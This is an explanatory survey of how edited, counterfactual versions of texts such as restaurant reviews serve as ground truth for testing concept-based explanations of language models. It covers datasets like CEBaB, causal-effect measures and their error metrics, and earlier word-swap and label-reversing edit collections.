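# Counterfactual text edits as ground truth for testing explanations of language models

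## Why testing an explanation needs edited texts

A counterfactual text edit is a rewritten version of a text that changes one property and keeps the rest the same. Researchers use these edits to test explanation methods, which estimate how much a property of a text influences a language model's output. If a method attributes a model's rating of a restaurant review mainly to the food, editing the review to describe worse food should clearly change the rating. Researchers can check this by running the model on both versions.

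Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) published *CEBaB*, the first large dataset of this kind with edits by people. Crowdworkers rewrote short restaurant reviews, changing one aspect at a time. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIBERTy* that such edits only approximate the effects they are supposed to measure, and instead generate texts from a simulated causal process. Both groups start from the problem that no ordinary collection of texts shows what a model's output depends on.

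### What a concept-based explanation claims

Abraham and colleagues illustrate their data with a toy review: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." It is positive about food and ambiance, negative about service, and silent on noise. These four aspects are its concepts. A concept is a property of a text that people can name and that takes one of a few values, here positive, negative or unknown (the review does not mention it). Changing one concept at a time gives texts like these, with an overall rating from one to five stars:

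| Change | Text | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| None | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | 4 |
| Food to negative | Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 2 |
| Food to unknown | Excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 3 |
| Ambiance to negative | Excellent lobster, but lousy decor and rude waiter. | 3 |
| Service to positive | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | 5 |
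| Noise to negative | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter, and noisy. | 3 |

The stars are human readers' judgements, whereas an explanation describes what one particular model (the explained model) does with the same texts. Suppose a classifier also gives the original review four stars. A concept-based explanation of that output might be that food matters most, and that changing what the review says about food from positive to negative would lower the classifier's rating by about two stars, while the same change for noise would barely lower it.

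Most work on explanation has scored single words rather than concepts. In the lobster review, the word "Excellent" applies to both the lobster and the decor, so a high score for that word doesn't show whether food or ambiance drove the rating. Scoring concepts avoids this problem, and also suits long documents and readers who are not engineers. Someone checking a hiring model wants to know how it uses experience and gender, not individual words in a CV. But someone has to name and label the concepts beforehand. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, consider this a drawback of datasets like CEBaB, because labelled concepts are hard to define and hard to match to a model's internal workings.

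### Why nobody can look up the right explanation

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, "Four stars, because the food was excellent" sounds like a good reason for a restaurant rating, but the model may just respond to the balance of pleasant and unpleasant words, whatever those words describe. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it.

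They argue that people cannot identify the faithful explanation by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need an explanation. For much the same reason, nobody can write down the correct explanations to test against. Correct labels do not help either, because they record what the model should have done, and an explanation method has to work on the model's mistakes too.

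An open model's weights are fully available, but they are millions of numbers, none of them labeled "food". Researchers can often find a trace of food quality in the model's internal states. But a model can encode a feature without using it in its decisions, as Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because there is no observable ground truth for a model's reasoning.

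Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Every explanation simplifies, so any method will misrepresent the model on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful a method is and on which inputs, which requires measurement.

### Why ordinary reviews do not settle it

Comparing unedited reviews may not isolate the effect of food on a model's ratings, because restaurants with good food plausibly tend to have good service as well. If an analyst ran the model on every review that praises the food and every review that criticizes it, the difference in average ratings could partly reflect what the reviews say about service.

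Suppose a model adds two stars to its predicted rating for good food and one star for good service, and that 80% of good-food reviews also describe good service, compared with 20% of bad-food reviews. The average predicted rating is then 2 + 1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 2.6 stars higher for good-food reviews, although the true effect of food is 2 stars. If the model instead added one star for good service and nothing for food, the difference would still be 0.6 stars. Collecting more reviews makes these estimates more precise but does not remove the error.

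Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, demonstrated the same failure on images simple enough to control completely. They trained a network to tell images of a horizontal bar from images of a vertical one. In the biased version of the data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training images, the network's output still did not depend on colour. When the researchers recoloured a bar and changed nothing else, the prediction stayed the same. They then applied TCAV, an explanation method that measures how sensitive a network's output is to movement along an internal direction associated with a concept. TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, although the true effect was zero. On balanced data, where colour and orientation were unrelated, it correctly gave zero.

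A careful restaurant owner may hire a good cook and also train the waiters. In causal inference, the owner's care is called a **confounder**, a factor that influences both the concept of interest (food) and other parts of the review (the remarks on service). An analyst who has recorded every confounder can compare reviews for which the confounders are the same. Goyal and colleagues doubt that this is possible for natural images in most cases, and it doesn't look much easier for reviews. Gat and colleagues argue more generally that, for any explanation method that uses only observed data, adding a hidden confounder can produce a second case where the texts look the same but two concepts' effects on some model are in the opposite order. The method gives the same ranking in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

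Bad food can cause other problems with a meal. If the lobster arrives burnt and the diner complains, the waiter may turn rude. Service is then a **mediator**, a factor through which food has part of its effect, and an analyst who holds service fixed leaves out that part. Gat and colleagues therefore hold confounders fixed and let mediators change, unless they want only the direct effect of food, in which case they hold mediators fixed too. An edited review can capture either the total or the direct effect, depending on what the editor leaves unchanged.

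An **intervention** sets a concept to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it. If somebody ruins the lobster in randomly chosen kitchens, the owner's care no longer affects whether the lobster is good, so a difference in the reviews must come from the lobster. A **counterfactual** applies the same idea to a single case, such as the review this diner would have written about this evening if the lobster had been terrible. Nobody can observe that review, because the diner had only one dinner. Deriving it exactly would require the full data-generating process, which is the complete causal account of how an evening out becomes a text. "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter" is an approximate counterfactual, which stands in for that unobserved review.

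Anyone with access to the model can easily run it on any text and record the output, but the edited text to compare with the original is missing.

### Other ways of judging explanations

Without such texts, researchers have mostly relied on indirect evidence, such as whether different methods agree. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared the word rankings that different methods gave for the same predictions. On DistilBERT, a small transformer model, nearly all the correlations were weak. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, correlated at only 0.04 to 0.18 across five datasets, where 1 means identical rankings. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that 21 of 25 data scientists interviewed had often seen methods disagree about one prediction, and it found no principled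 way in use for deciding between them. Disagreement does not even show that a method is wrong, since methods often compute different quantities, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). Agreement is no better as evidence, because two methods that both mistake service for food will agree.

Another approach compares explanations with words that people have marked. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven datasets in which annotators had highlighted the evidence for the right answer. They state that overlap with these highlights measures plausibility and does not establish that the model relied on the words. To test faithfulness, they proposed deleting the words an explanation picks out and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. This is much closer to what the problem needs because it intervenes on the model's input, but deletion can leave a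 text unlike anything the model met in training. If the remaining text is "Lobster and decor, but rude waiter", for example, confidence may drop because the phrasing is odd.

Another test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected over 2,100 predictions from students, before and after they saw explanations from five methods. Few methods clearly helped. LIME raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points on tables of personal data. A method based on comparison with typical examples raised it by about 10 points when students predicted the output for altered inputs. The students' ratings of the explanations did not appear to predict which ones helped.

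Studies with people are expensive, so Poché and colleagues had language models do the predicting in ConSim. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, casts doubt on using models in place of people. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanation, the simulating models matched the explained model's answers more than 70% of the time on several datasets. Always giving the correct label would have scored 50%, because the researchers had balanced the explained model's right and wrong answers. When they hid the class names, a dummy explanation that only revealed which class was which beat every real method. A good score on such a test may reflect what the predictor already knew, so it is hard to tell how much the explanation contributed.

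### What a direct test requires

Abraham and colleagues set out three requirements for a more direct test. The first is to change a specific concept in the input without changing the other information that usually goes with it. The second is to observe how the model's output changes, and the third is to score each explanation method on how accurately it predicted that change.

In the lobster review, an editor writes "Terrible lobster" and leaves the comments on the decor and the waiter unchanged. Suppose the explained model's rating falls from 4 stars to 2.5. A method that estimated the effect of food at 1.4 stars was nearly right, while one that estimated 0.2 was badly off, even if its explanation sounded sensible and many other methods agreed with it. The test also works when the model's rating is unreasonable, because it compares explanations with the model's own behaviour, not with human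 opinion about the correct rating.

Running the model twice is easy, and the scoring is arithmetic. Nearly all the difficulty is in meeting the first requirement, because an editor who tries to make the lobster sound bad can easily make the waiter sound a little ruder too.

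## What a pair of texts measures

A slightly ruder waiter spoils the edit if the quality of the lobster has no influence on the waiter, because the editor has then changed two things and the pair no longer isolates the effect of food. But if bad food tends to make waiters rude, some of that rudeness may belong in the effect. To settle such cases, researchers draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each factor to everything it directly influences.

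### From the restaurant to the model's output

The graph that Abraham and colleagues use for restaurant reviews starts with U, the circumstances of the visit, including the restaurant, the evening and the person judging it. Arrows run from U to four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise). A separate factor, V, covers aspects of the writing, and Gat and colleagues give style, syntax and length as examples. The concepts and V produce the text. The model reads the text and outputs a probability for each possible rating.

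The model's only input is the review, so food can affect its output only through the review's words. The graph also has no arrow from food to service, and the two are correlated in ordinary reviews only because U influences both. If this graph is right, matching reviews on service, ambiance and noise removes the confounding.

Gat and colleagues leave the diner's own star rating out of the matching, because matching on it would introduce a new error. They add the rating to the graph, with an arrow from each of the four concepts. Among three-star reviews, good food will often go with bad service, because a restaurant with good food and good service would usually have earned more stars. This happens even if food and service are unrelated across all restaurants. The star rating is a **collider**, a variable that two others both influence.

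Writing style (V) causes less trouble because it has no connection to the concepts in this graph. Its influence averages out over many reviews, but may not in a small sample. For example, if a model has learned that long reviews tend to be negative, and the few bad-food reviews in the sample happen to be long, food will seem to matter more than it does.

### The effect on one review and the average effect

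Researchers write do(food = bad) for an intervention that makes the food bad in every restaurant. The **causal concept effect** (CaCE), which Goyal and colleagues introduced for image classifiers, compares two such interventions:

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(food = bad)] − E[f(X) | do(food = good)]

Here f(X) is the model's output on the text X, and E is the average over everything the intervention leaves free to vary. Goyal and colleagues note that this is the average treatment effect from causal inference, with a concept in place of the treatment. They first define it for a concept with two values, and for a concept with more values they compare two at a time. Swapping the two values reverses the sign of the effect, so Abraham and colleagues take absolute values before averaging when they define a single figure for how much a concept matters.

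The **individual causal concept effect** (ICaCE) concerns a single review x, which a diner wrote about one particular evening u:

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(food = bad, U = u)] − f(x)

This formula still contains an average because Abraham and colleagues fix the evening but not V. The first term averages over all the reviews the diner might have written about the same evening with worse food. Toker and colleagues fix every background factor, including those behind the writing, so only one such review is possible. Gat and colleagues also hold that V should stay fixed for the individual effect. If an editor turns the clipped phrases of the lobster review into a long, rambling complaint, the result is one of several acceptable reviews under the first definition but the wrong text under the stricter one.

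The empirical ICaCE is the model's output on an edited review minus its output on the original, with the edited review replacing the unobserved one. This difference is called the **reference effect**, and its average over all pairs for a given concept change is the empirical CaCE.

Abraham and colleagues score an explanation method by measuring the distance between its estimate and the reference effect for each pair, then averaging these distances to get the **ICaCE-Error**. The order matters. Suppose worse food lowers a model's rating by two stars for a review mostly about the food, but doesn't change the rating for a review that mentions food in passing. A method that estimates a one-star drop for both gets the average effect exactly right, but its ICaCE-Error is one star. Abraham and colleagues chose the stricter score because they think the most practical question is why a model gave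 a particular output for an actual input.

### Three ways to measure the error

The outputs are usually lists of probabilities, so the distance between two effects needs a definition. Suppose a model sorts reviews into good, middling and bad. It outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the original lobster review and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) for the version with terrible lobster. Subtracting the first list from the second gives a reference effect of (−0.5, 0.1, 0.4), which is a shift of probability from "good" mostly to "bad".

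Abraham and colleagues use three distances:

- **Cosine distance** compares directions. It is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two effects, so it runs from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions).
- **L2 distance** is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two effects.
- **Norm difference** compares sizes only. The size of the reference effect is √(0.25 + 0.01 + 0.16), or about 0.65.

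The following table scores four possible explanations against the reference effect.

| Explanation | Estimated effect | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true effect | (−0.25, 0.05, 0.2) | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| The reverse of the true effect | (0.5, −0.1, −0.4) | 2 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Right size, wrong class | (−0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0 |
| No effect | (0, 0, 0) | undefined | 0.65 | 0.65 |

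Cosine distance gives the first explanation a perfect score, although the explanation underestimates the effect by half. Norm difference gives the second a perfect score, even though it wrongly predicts that worse food makes the model more favourable. L2 distance detects both errors, but a single L2 figure doesn't show whether the size or the direction was wrong. L2 distance also ignores the order of the classes, so mistakenly moving probability to a neighbouring rating is penalised as much as moving it to a distant one.

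Toker and colleagues report the mean of the three distances, which is almost the same for the first and third explanations (0.22 and 0.21). Someone who wants to know how strongly the model reacts to food would probably prefer the third, while someone who wants to know which rating becomes more likely would prefer the first.

### Getting the order right

Many explanation methods produce importance scores on their own scales, so it is unfair to compare the scores directly with changes in probability. Gat and colleagues therefore propose a weaker requirement, **order-faithfulness**. A method is order-faithful if it gives one concept change a higher expected score than another exactly when the first change has the higher CaCE, so a method that halves every effect still passes. They consider this a necessary condition for faithfulness, since a method misdescribes a hiring model if it ranks gender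 below experience when gender has the larger effect.

This definition compares signed numbers, so a drop of two stars ranks below a drop of one. Ranking concepts by overall importance, as Toker and colleagues do for some of their tests, requires comparing absolute values.

Toker and colleagues also turn the requirement into a score for single texts. Suppose that making the waiter ruder in a review has a reference effect of (−0.2, 0.15, 0.05), while making the food worse has the effect (−0.5, 0.1, 0.4) from before. Subtracting the service effect from the food effect gives (−0.3, −0.05, 0.35), with the signs minus, minus, plus. If the same subtraction on the explanation's estimates gives (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), the signs are minus, plus, plus. Two of the three signs agree, so the score is 2/3.

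Gat and colleagues prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. For simplicity, the proof treats the model's output as a single number, such as a star rating. It goes as follows:

1. Let x* be the true counterfactual of a review and x′ the stand-in for it. Assume that f(x′) = f(x*) + ε, where the error ε averages zero.
2. Average over all reviews. The errors cancel, so the expected output on the stand-ins equals the expected output on the true counterfactuals, which is E[f(X) | do(food = bad)].
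3. Do the same for good food and subtract. The expected result is exactly the CaCE.
4. Since this holds for every concept change, the expected estimates are in the same order as the true effects.

The second half of the theorem is the previous section's hidden-confounder argument against methods that use only observed data. For example, suppose a model's rating rises by two stars when the food goes from bad to good, and by one star when the service does. Suppose also that a hidden factor H is present exactly when the food is bad. A second model starts from the first model's rating, adds two stars if the food is bad, and subtracts two if H is present. On every naturally occurring review, the two adjustments cancel, so the models give the same ratings.

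An intervention separates them, because improving the food does not remove H. In the second model, good food loses the two-star bonus that bad food had, so the effect of food is 2 − 2 = 0 stars, while the effect of service is still one star. A method that sees only natural data cannot tell the two models apart. (The published proof has the plus and minus signs the other way round, which would increase the effect of food. With the signs as given here, the argument works.)

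This example is extreme because H has to match bad food perfectly, and the second model has to respond to H even though H is not in the text. Gat and colleagues let the model respond to something outside the text to keep the proof simple, and suggest that H could instead alter the text before the model reads it. The example proves that methods without counterfactuals have no general guarantee, but it does not show how often they fail.

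### The assumption behind the guarantee

The first half of the theorem depends almost entirely on step 1. Gat and colleagues include zero average error in their definition of an approximate counterfactual, so the guarantee applies to any text that meets the definition. The proof cannot establish whether the texts that people or language models write meet it, so that has to be tested empirically.

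Suppose that bad food truly lowers a model's rating by 2.0 stars and a rude waiter lowers it by 1.5. If editors tend to describe bad food too mildly and rude waiters too vividly, the measured effects might be 1.6 and 1.9 stars, which puts them in the wrong order. Collecting more edits of the same kind would make this wrong answer look more certain. If the editors were too mild about both by 0.3 stars, the order would still be right. A correct ranking therefore requires somewhat weaker assumptions than the theorem makes, since the edits can be biased as long as the biases do not differ by more than the true effects do.

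The error also depends on the model being explained, so an edited text that is a good stand-in when testing one model can be a poor one when testing another. For example, adding three exclamation marks has no effect on a model that ignores punctuation, but it may shift the output of a model that has learned to associate them with anger.

Gat and colleagues recommend averaging over several stand-ins for each text to reduce random error, but averaging does not reduce a bias that all the stand-ins share.

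Even random errors in the edits affect the ICaCE-Error, because distances cannot be negative and so do not cancel. Suppose the true effect for two reviews is a drop of two stars, and the edited texts give drops of 1.5 and 2.5. The average is right, but a perfect explanation, which estimates a two-star drop for both, is half a star off each time, so its ICaCE-Error is 0.5. Noisy edits therefore keep even a perfect method from reaching zero error, and a method that reproduced the editors' quirks could score better than one that found the true effects.

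### What else changes when a concept changes

A label such as "negative" covers many wordings. For food, it can cover both "inedible" and "a little dry", and a model may react to them very differently. One original text in CEBaB is "The food was average, but the service was terrible", and most annotators labelled the food as negative. The editor made it positive by changing "average" to "above average". This counts as the same concept change as going from "disgusting" to "superb".

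A true intervention would produce mild and harsh wordings in the same proportions as diners do. If an editor always chooses strong words, the measured effect will be too large, even when the edit changes the right concept to the right value. Editors differ in such choices, and Abraham and colleagues found that two edits with the same goal can receive different star ratings.

Edits can also change properties that nobody has labelled. Social scientists face the same problem when they study how texts affect readers. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) uses the term **latent treatments** for the properties whose effects an analyst wants to know, such as the topics or arguments in a message. The analyst can usually assign texts to readers at random, but cannot assign a property by itself, because every text that contains a given argument also has a length, a tone and a vocabulary.

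To attribute the readers' responses to the measured properties, the analyst needs a further assumption, called sufficiency. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* credits its formulation to Fong and Grimmer (2018). Sufficiency requires two texts with the same measured properties to have the same average effect across all readers, though they may affect an individual reader differently. Fong and Grimmer showed that this is equivalent to assuming that any unmeasured property affecting the response is uncorrelated with the measured ones.

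A test of an explained model has one reader, the model, so differences between readers cannot average out. Differences between texts can, but only if the unlabelled properties do not change systematically with the concept. Suppose that worse food by itself lowers a model's rating by 1.5 stars, but in 40% of the edits the editor also makes the whole review angrier, which lowers the rating by another 0.5 stars. The average measured effect is 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.7 stars. Checking the concept labels would not reveal the problem, because the angry and calm versions have the same labels for food, service, ambiance and noise.

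Some edits are hard to make without changing something else in the text. To make the food "unknown" in a review, an editor usually deletes the remarks about it, which shortens the review. If the model has learned that long reviews tend to be negative, part of the measured effect will come from the change in length.

The extra anger in the example is less clearly an error, because the same pair of texts can be read differently depending on the assumed graph. In the graph above, tone belongs to V and has no connection with food, so the additional 0.2 stars should not count toward the effect of food on the model. But real diners probably write more angrily after a bad meal. If the graph had an arrow from food to tone, the anger would be part of that effect, and an editor who kept the tone calm would underestimate it.

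### Rerunning the evening

The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out a three-step procedure for deriving a counterfactual from the full data-generating process. In *CoBe*, a test of how well language models make counterfactual edits, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a short text in which Lee Harvey Oswald, probably acting alone, shot President Kennedy, and Kennedy died. The counterfactual question is what would have happened if Oswald had not fired.

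1. **Abduction.** Use the known facts to infer the background conditions. There was no second gunman, and Kennedy's schedule and security were as they were on that day.
2. **Action.** Stop Oswald from firing, without changing anything that led up to it.
3. **Prediction.** Work out the consequences with the background held fixed. Kennedy survives.

If it turns out that Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, somebody else must have, since Kennedy did die. This reasoning keeps the outcome and revises the background, which is the reverse of what a counterfactual requires.

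An editor can easily slip from one kind of reasoning into the other. In another example from Raghavan and colleagues, a surgeon sees a fractured femur on a scan and schedules an operation. The requested edit was to have the surgeon recommend physiotherapy instead. The fracture should remain, because it came before the decision, and the hospital staff should be puzzled. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the scan to show an intact bone, which makes physiotherapy a sensible choice. The equivalent mistake in a restaurant review would be to make the lobster terrible by moving the dinner to a cheap cafeteria. The review would be believable, but it would describe a different evening. On average, three leading models from early 2026 got 54% of the test's edits right, counting only edits that passed every check.

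A **structural counterfactual** is a text produced by carrying out all three steps in a fully specified causal model. An approximate counterfactual relies on someone's guess about the background and the consequences, and usually nobody can check that guess, even if it is excellent.

The difficulty begins with abduction, because the text rarely contains enough information. Suppose every waiter has a level of patience from 1 to 10, with each level equally common. When the food is good, a waiter is friendly at level 3 or above. When the food is bad, the guests complain, and a waiter needs at least level 6 to stay friendly. A review that praises both the lobster and the waiter shows only that the waiter's patience was at least 3. With bad food, a waiter at level 8 would have stayed friendly but one at level 4 would have turned rude, so the review doesn't determine the counterfactual.

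A real dinner leaves no record of the number, but someone who simulated the evening would have one and could rerun the simulation with worse food. Toker and colleagues generate their texts this way, with a language model writing the text as the last step.

### Direct and total effects

In this example, service is a mediator. The **total effect** of food includes any change it causes in the waiter's behaviour, while the **direct effect** holds that behaviour fixed. Suppose a model takes off two stars for bad food and one for bad service. If the waiter's patience level is 4, the direct effect of bad food is a drop of two stars, and the total effect is a drop of three because the service becomes bad too. If the level is 8, both effects are a drop of two stars.

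Of the eight patience levels that fit a review with good food and a friendly waiter, three (3, 4 and 5) would lead to rudeness. The average total effect for such reviews is therefore 2 + 3/8, or about 2.4 stars. Any single edited text gives an effect of either two or three stars. To get 2.4 from a set of edits, the editors would have to make the waiter rude in three out of eight cases, but they can't learn this proportion from the reviews.

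The two effects are equal for "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". The waiter was rude even when the food was good, so in this imagined world worse food does not change the service.

Abraham and colleagues asked editors to change one aspect of a review and keep everything else constant. Their causal graph has no arrows between concepts, so the direct and total effects of a concept are the same. But if bad food makes waiters rude in reality, the edits measure only the direct effect of food, at least when the editors follow the instruction.

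Gat and colleagues tried both kinds of edit on a patient's message describing a severe cough, a sore throat and a weakened sense of taste. In their graph, a bad cough can cause a sore throat. For the direct effect, they told GPT-4 to make the cough milder and keep the other two symptoms fixed, and it did so. For the total effect, they told it to keep only the loss of taste fixed and mentioned that a cough could affect the throat. One of the two resulting texts left the sore throat almost as it was, while the other reduced it to a slight soreness. Both outcomes are possible, since a milder cough doesn't necessarily ease a sore throat. But Gat and colleagues point out that a language model may not produce them in the right proportions, and suggest generating several texts and perhaps weighting them by how likely each outcome is.

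Toker and colleagues compared similar prompts on simulated personal statements by job applicants, using the total effect as the reference. One prompt told the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to keep the confounders fixed and named the mediators, which could change. Another told it to keep every other concept fixed, which in effect targets the direct effect. Toker and colleagues describe the first prompt as the best of the four they tried, but the second did slightly better in their figures, with an average error of 0.54 against 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58 against 0.54. A plausible reason is that the model's guesses about the mediators added more error than leaving the mediators alone.

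## Earlier datasets built by word swaps and label-changing edits

Researchers had been making pairs of original and edited texts for several years before CEBaB, mostly to detect bias in classifiers or to train better ones, and rarely to test explanations. These pairs can still be used to test explanations if it is clear what each edit changed and what it left unchanged. Writing the sentences from scratch is the easiest way to ensure this.

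### Swapping names and pronouns

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduces the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which is built from eleven sentence templates. Each template has a slot for a person, and seven also have a slot for an emotion word. Filling the slots gives pairs such as "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated". The person slot has 60 options (40 first names and 20 phrases like "my son"), and each emotion slot has 20, so the corpus has 7 × 60 × 20 + 4 × 60 = 8,640 sentences.

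Kiritchenko and Mohammad gave these sentences to 219 systems that teams had entered in a competition to predict how strongly a tweet expresses an emotion, on a scale from 0 to 1. The teams learned the purpose of the extra sentences only afterwards. Depending on the emotion, 75% to 86% of the systems gave consistently higher scores to sentences about one gender. The average differences were small, at most 0.03, but the largest difference on a single pair was 0.34.

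On the anger task, 12 of 46 systems showed no significant difference between the genders overall. But on individual pairs their scores typically moved by about 0.04, up on some and down on others, at least twice as much as for the systems with a consistent bias. Explaining such a system by saying that gender has no influence on it would be about right for the average effect (CaCE) but wrong for many individual sentences (ICaCE).

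Only the words in the person slot change between sentences, so the comparison is nearly perfectly controlled. Names are the weak point, since "Latoya" and "Heather" differ in more than the race people associate with them. Kiritchenko and Mohammad therefore compared averages over sets of names, which reduces the influence of any one name. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers frequently use the corpus to check sentiment and toxicity classifiers.

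Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, used word swaps for the same purpose as CEBaB, to score an explanation method. They were testing their own method, which trains a second copy of a language model to ignore a concept. They also wanted to train classifiers on the data, but the original sentences were so short that a classifier could memorise which emotion words go with which label. They therefore expanded the corpus to 33,738 sentences from 42 templates, adding places, times, family members and filler sentences. "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" is paired with a sentence about Dan, which also changes "she" to "he", and with one about Nia, which changes only the race associated with the name.

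Feder and colleagues controlled the training data, so they could also vary how strongly gender or race correlated with particular emotions. The table gives the resulting reference effects on a classifier based on BERT, an early transformer model. Each figure is the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities, averaged over the test texts. The last row comes from a separate experiment on reviews.

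| Concept changed | Little or no correlation with the label | Weak correlation | Stronger correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.086 | 0.113 | 0.210 |
| Race | 0.014 | 0.027 | 0.345 |
| Adjectives | 0.397 | 0.376 | 0.634 |

For the adjectives, Feder and colleagues took 10,000 product and film reviews and used software that labels parts of speech to find and delete every adjective. "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table". This method works on real reviews and needs no human editors, but like other deletion tests it can damage the grammar, as they acknowledge.

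Feder and colleagues compared the reference effects with a simple estimate from unedited texts: the difference between the model's average output with and without the concept. In the first column, this estimate was only 0.01 for adjectives, against a reference effect of 0.397. They treat the gap as a failure of correlation-based estimates, but some of it may come from how the two measures are calculated. Deleting "lovely" makes a good review less positive, and deleting "awful" makes a bad review less negative. The reference effect uses the absolute value of the change for each text, so both changes count, but they largely cancel in a difference between two averages.

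Feder and colleagues also wanted to measure the effect of a review's topic, but could not make pairs for it. Deleting the words associated with a topic does not produce a review about something else, so somebody would have to rewrite the whole text. Food quality in a restaurant review is similarly hard to change with a list of words, because people express it in too many ways and a word like "cold" is a complaint about soup but not about beer.

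### Asking people to reverse the label

People can make edits that no word list could. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired crowdworkers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa. They recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and accepted only US residents who had completed at least 500 tasks there and had an approval rate above 97%. Of the 713 workers who took part, 518 have edits in the final datasets.

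The researchers set aside the longest fifth of the reviews, sampled 2,500 of the rest, and gave each to two workers with three instructions:

- The new label must apply to the edited review.
- The review must remain coherent.
- The worker must make no unnecessary changes.

The researchers read every edited review over four weeks and rejected about 2%, either because the sentiment had not changed or because the text was spam. They approved neither edit for 60 of the original reviews. For each of the remaining 2,440, they kept one approved edit, choosing at random if they had approved both.

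The two editors of a review often changed different words. To measure this, Kaushik and colleagues divided the number of positions that both editors had changed by the number that at least one had changed. For example, if one editor changes the third, eighth and ninth words and the other changes the third and twelfth, they share one position out of four, or 25%. The average over all reviews was 25.5%. It was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and punctuation marks and 16.2% for the longest reviews, presumably because longer reviews offer more ways to reverse the verdict.

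Some editors replaced adjectives or inserted new ones, and some put praise in quotation marks to make it sarcastic. One changed a reviewer's "3 stars out of 10" to 8. Another changed a statement that a hidden world is fantastic to say that it is "supposed to be fantastic".

Kaushik and colleagues also collected edits for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Workers changed only the premise or only the hypothesis, writing one version for each of the two labels the pair did not already have. For example, with the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", a worker changed the hypothesis "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts the premise. Three other workers then checked the label of each edited pair. The researchers resolved any disagreements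 and discarded about 9% of the data.

The main purpose was to train classifiers that depend less on accidental patterns. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 80% accuracy on original reviews but only 51% on edited ones, no better than guessing. Among other things, it had learned to associate "romantic" with praise and "horror" with criticism. Editors had no reason to change these words, so they appear equally often with both labels in the combined data, and a classifier trained on that data does not rely on them. BERT was more robust, and its accuracy fell only from 87% to 82%.

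These pairs hold the genre fixed, so they cannot measure how much genre affects a model. They measure the joint effect of everything the editor changed, which probably includes more than sentiment. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original reviews from edited ones, and it was right 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. BERT could not have done this from sentiment alone, because both groups were about half positive and half negative. The edits must have left other traces, and a model being explained could react to those too.

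Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, preferred experts to crowdworkers for editing. They argue that the people who built a test set best understand what it is meant to test, and that this is hard to convey to others. Researchers made small changes to test items from ten existing datasets, usually so that the correct answer changed. They did not look at any model's outputs while editing, since this would have biased the edits towards that model's weaknesses. Each edit took one to three minutes for most datasets, but 10 to 15 minutes for grammatical analysis.

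One sentence for grammatical analysis was "They demanded talks with local US commanders." Changing the last three words to "great urgency" makes "with" belong to "demanded" instead of "talks". The model tested got both versions right for only 17% of such pairs. On film reviews edited from the same originals that Kaushik and colleagues used, a BERT model's accuracy was 84%, down from 94% on the originals, while people scored about 94% on both.

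Contrast sets test whether a model's answers are correct, but the same pairs could also test explanations if the editors recorded what they changed. For a dataset about the order of events, Gardner and colleagues recorded whether each edit changed the order of mention, the verb tense or a word like "before". But some edits changed more than one of these, and most label-changing datasets have no such record.

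### Why a new label does not isolate a concept

Suppose an editor makes the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" negative by changing it to "Terrible lobster, lousy decor and rude waiter", and the rating from the model being explained falls from four stars to one. One explanation attributes two of the three lost stars to the food and one to the decor, while another attributes one to the food and two to the decor. Both correctly predict the total drop, so comparing these two reviews cannot show which explanation is better.

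Another editor might have changed only the food, or added "I won't be coming back" and changed none of the four aspects. All of these edits would be correct, because the instruction specifies only the overall verdict. Averaging over many such pairs gives the effect of reversing the verdict in whatever ways editors favour, not the effect of the food aspect.

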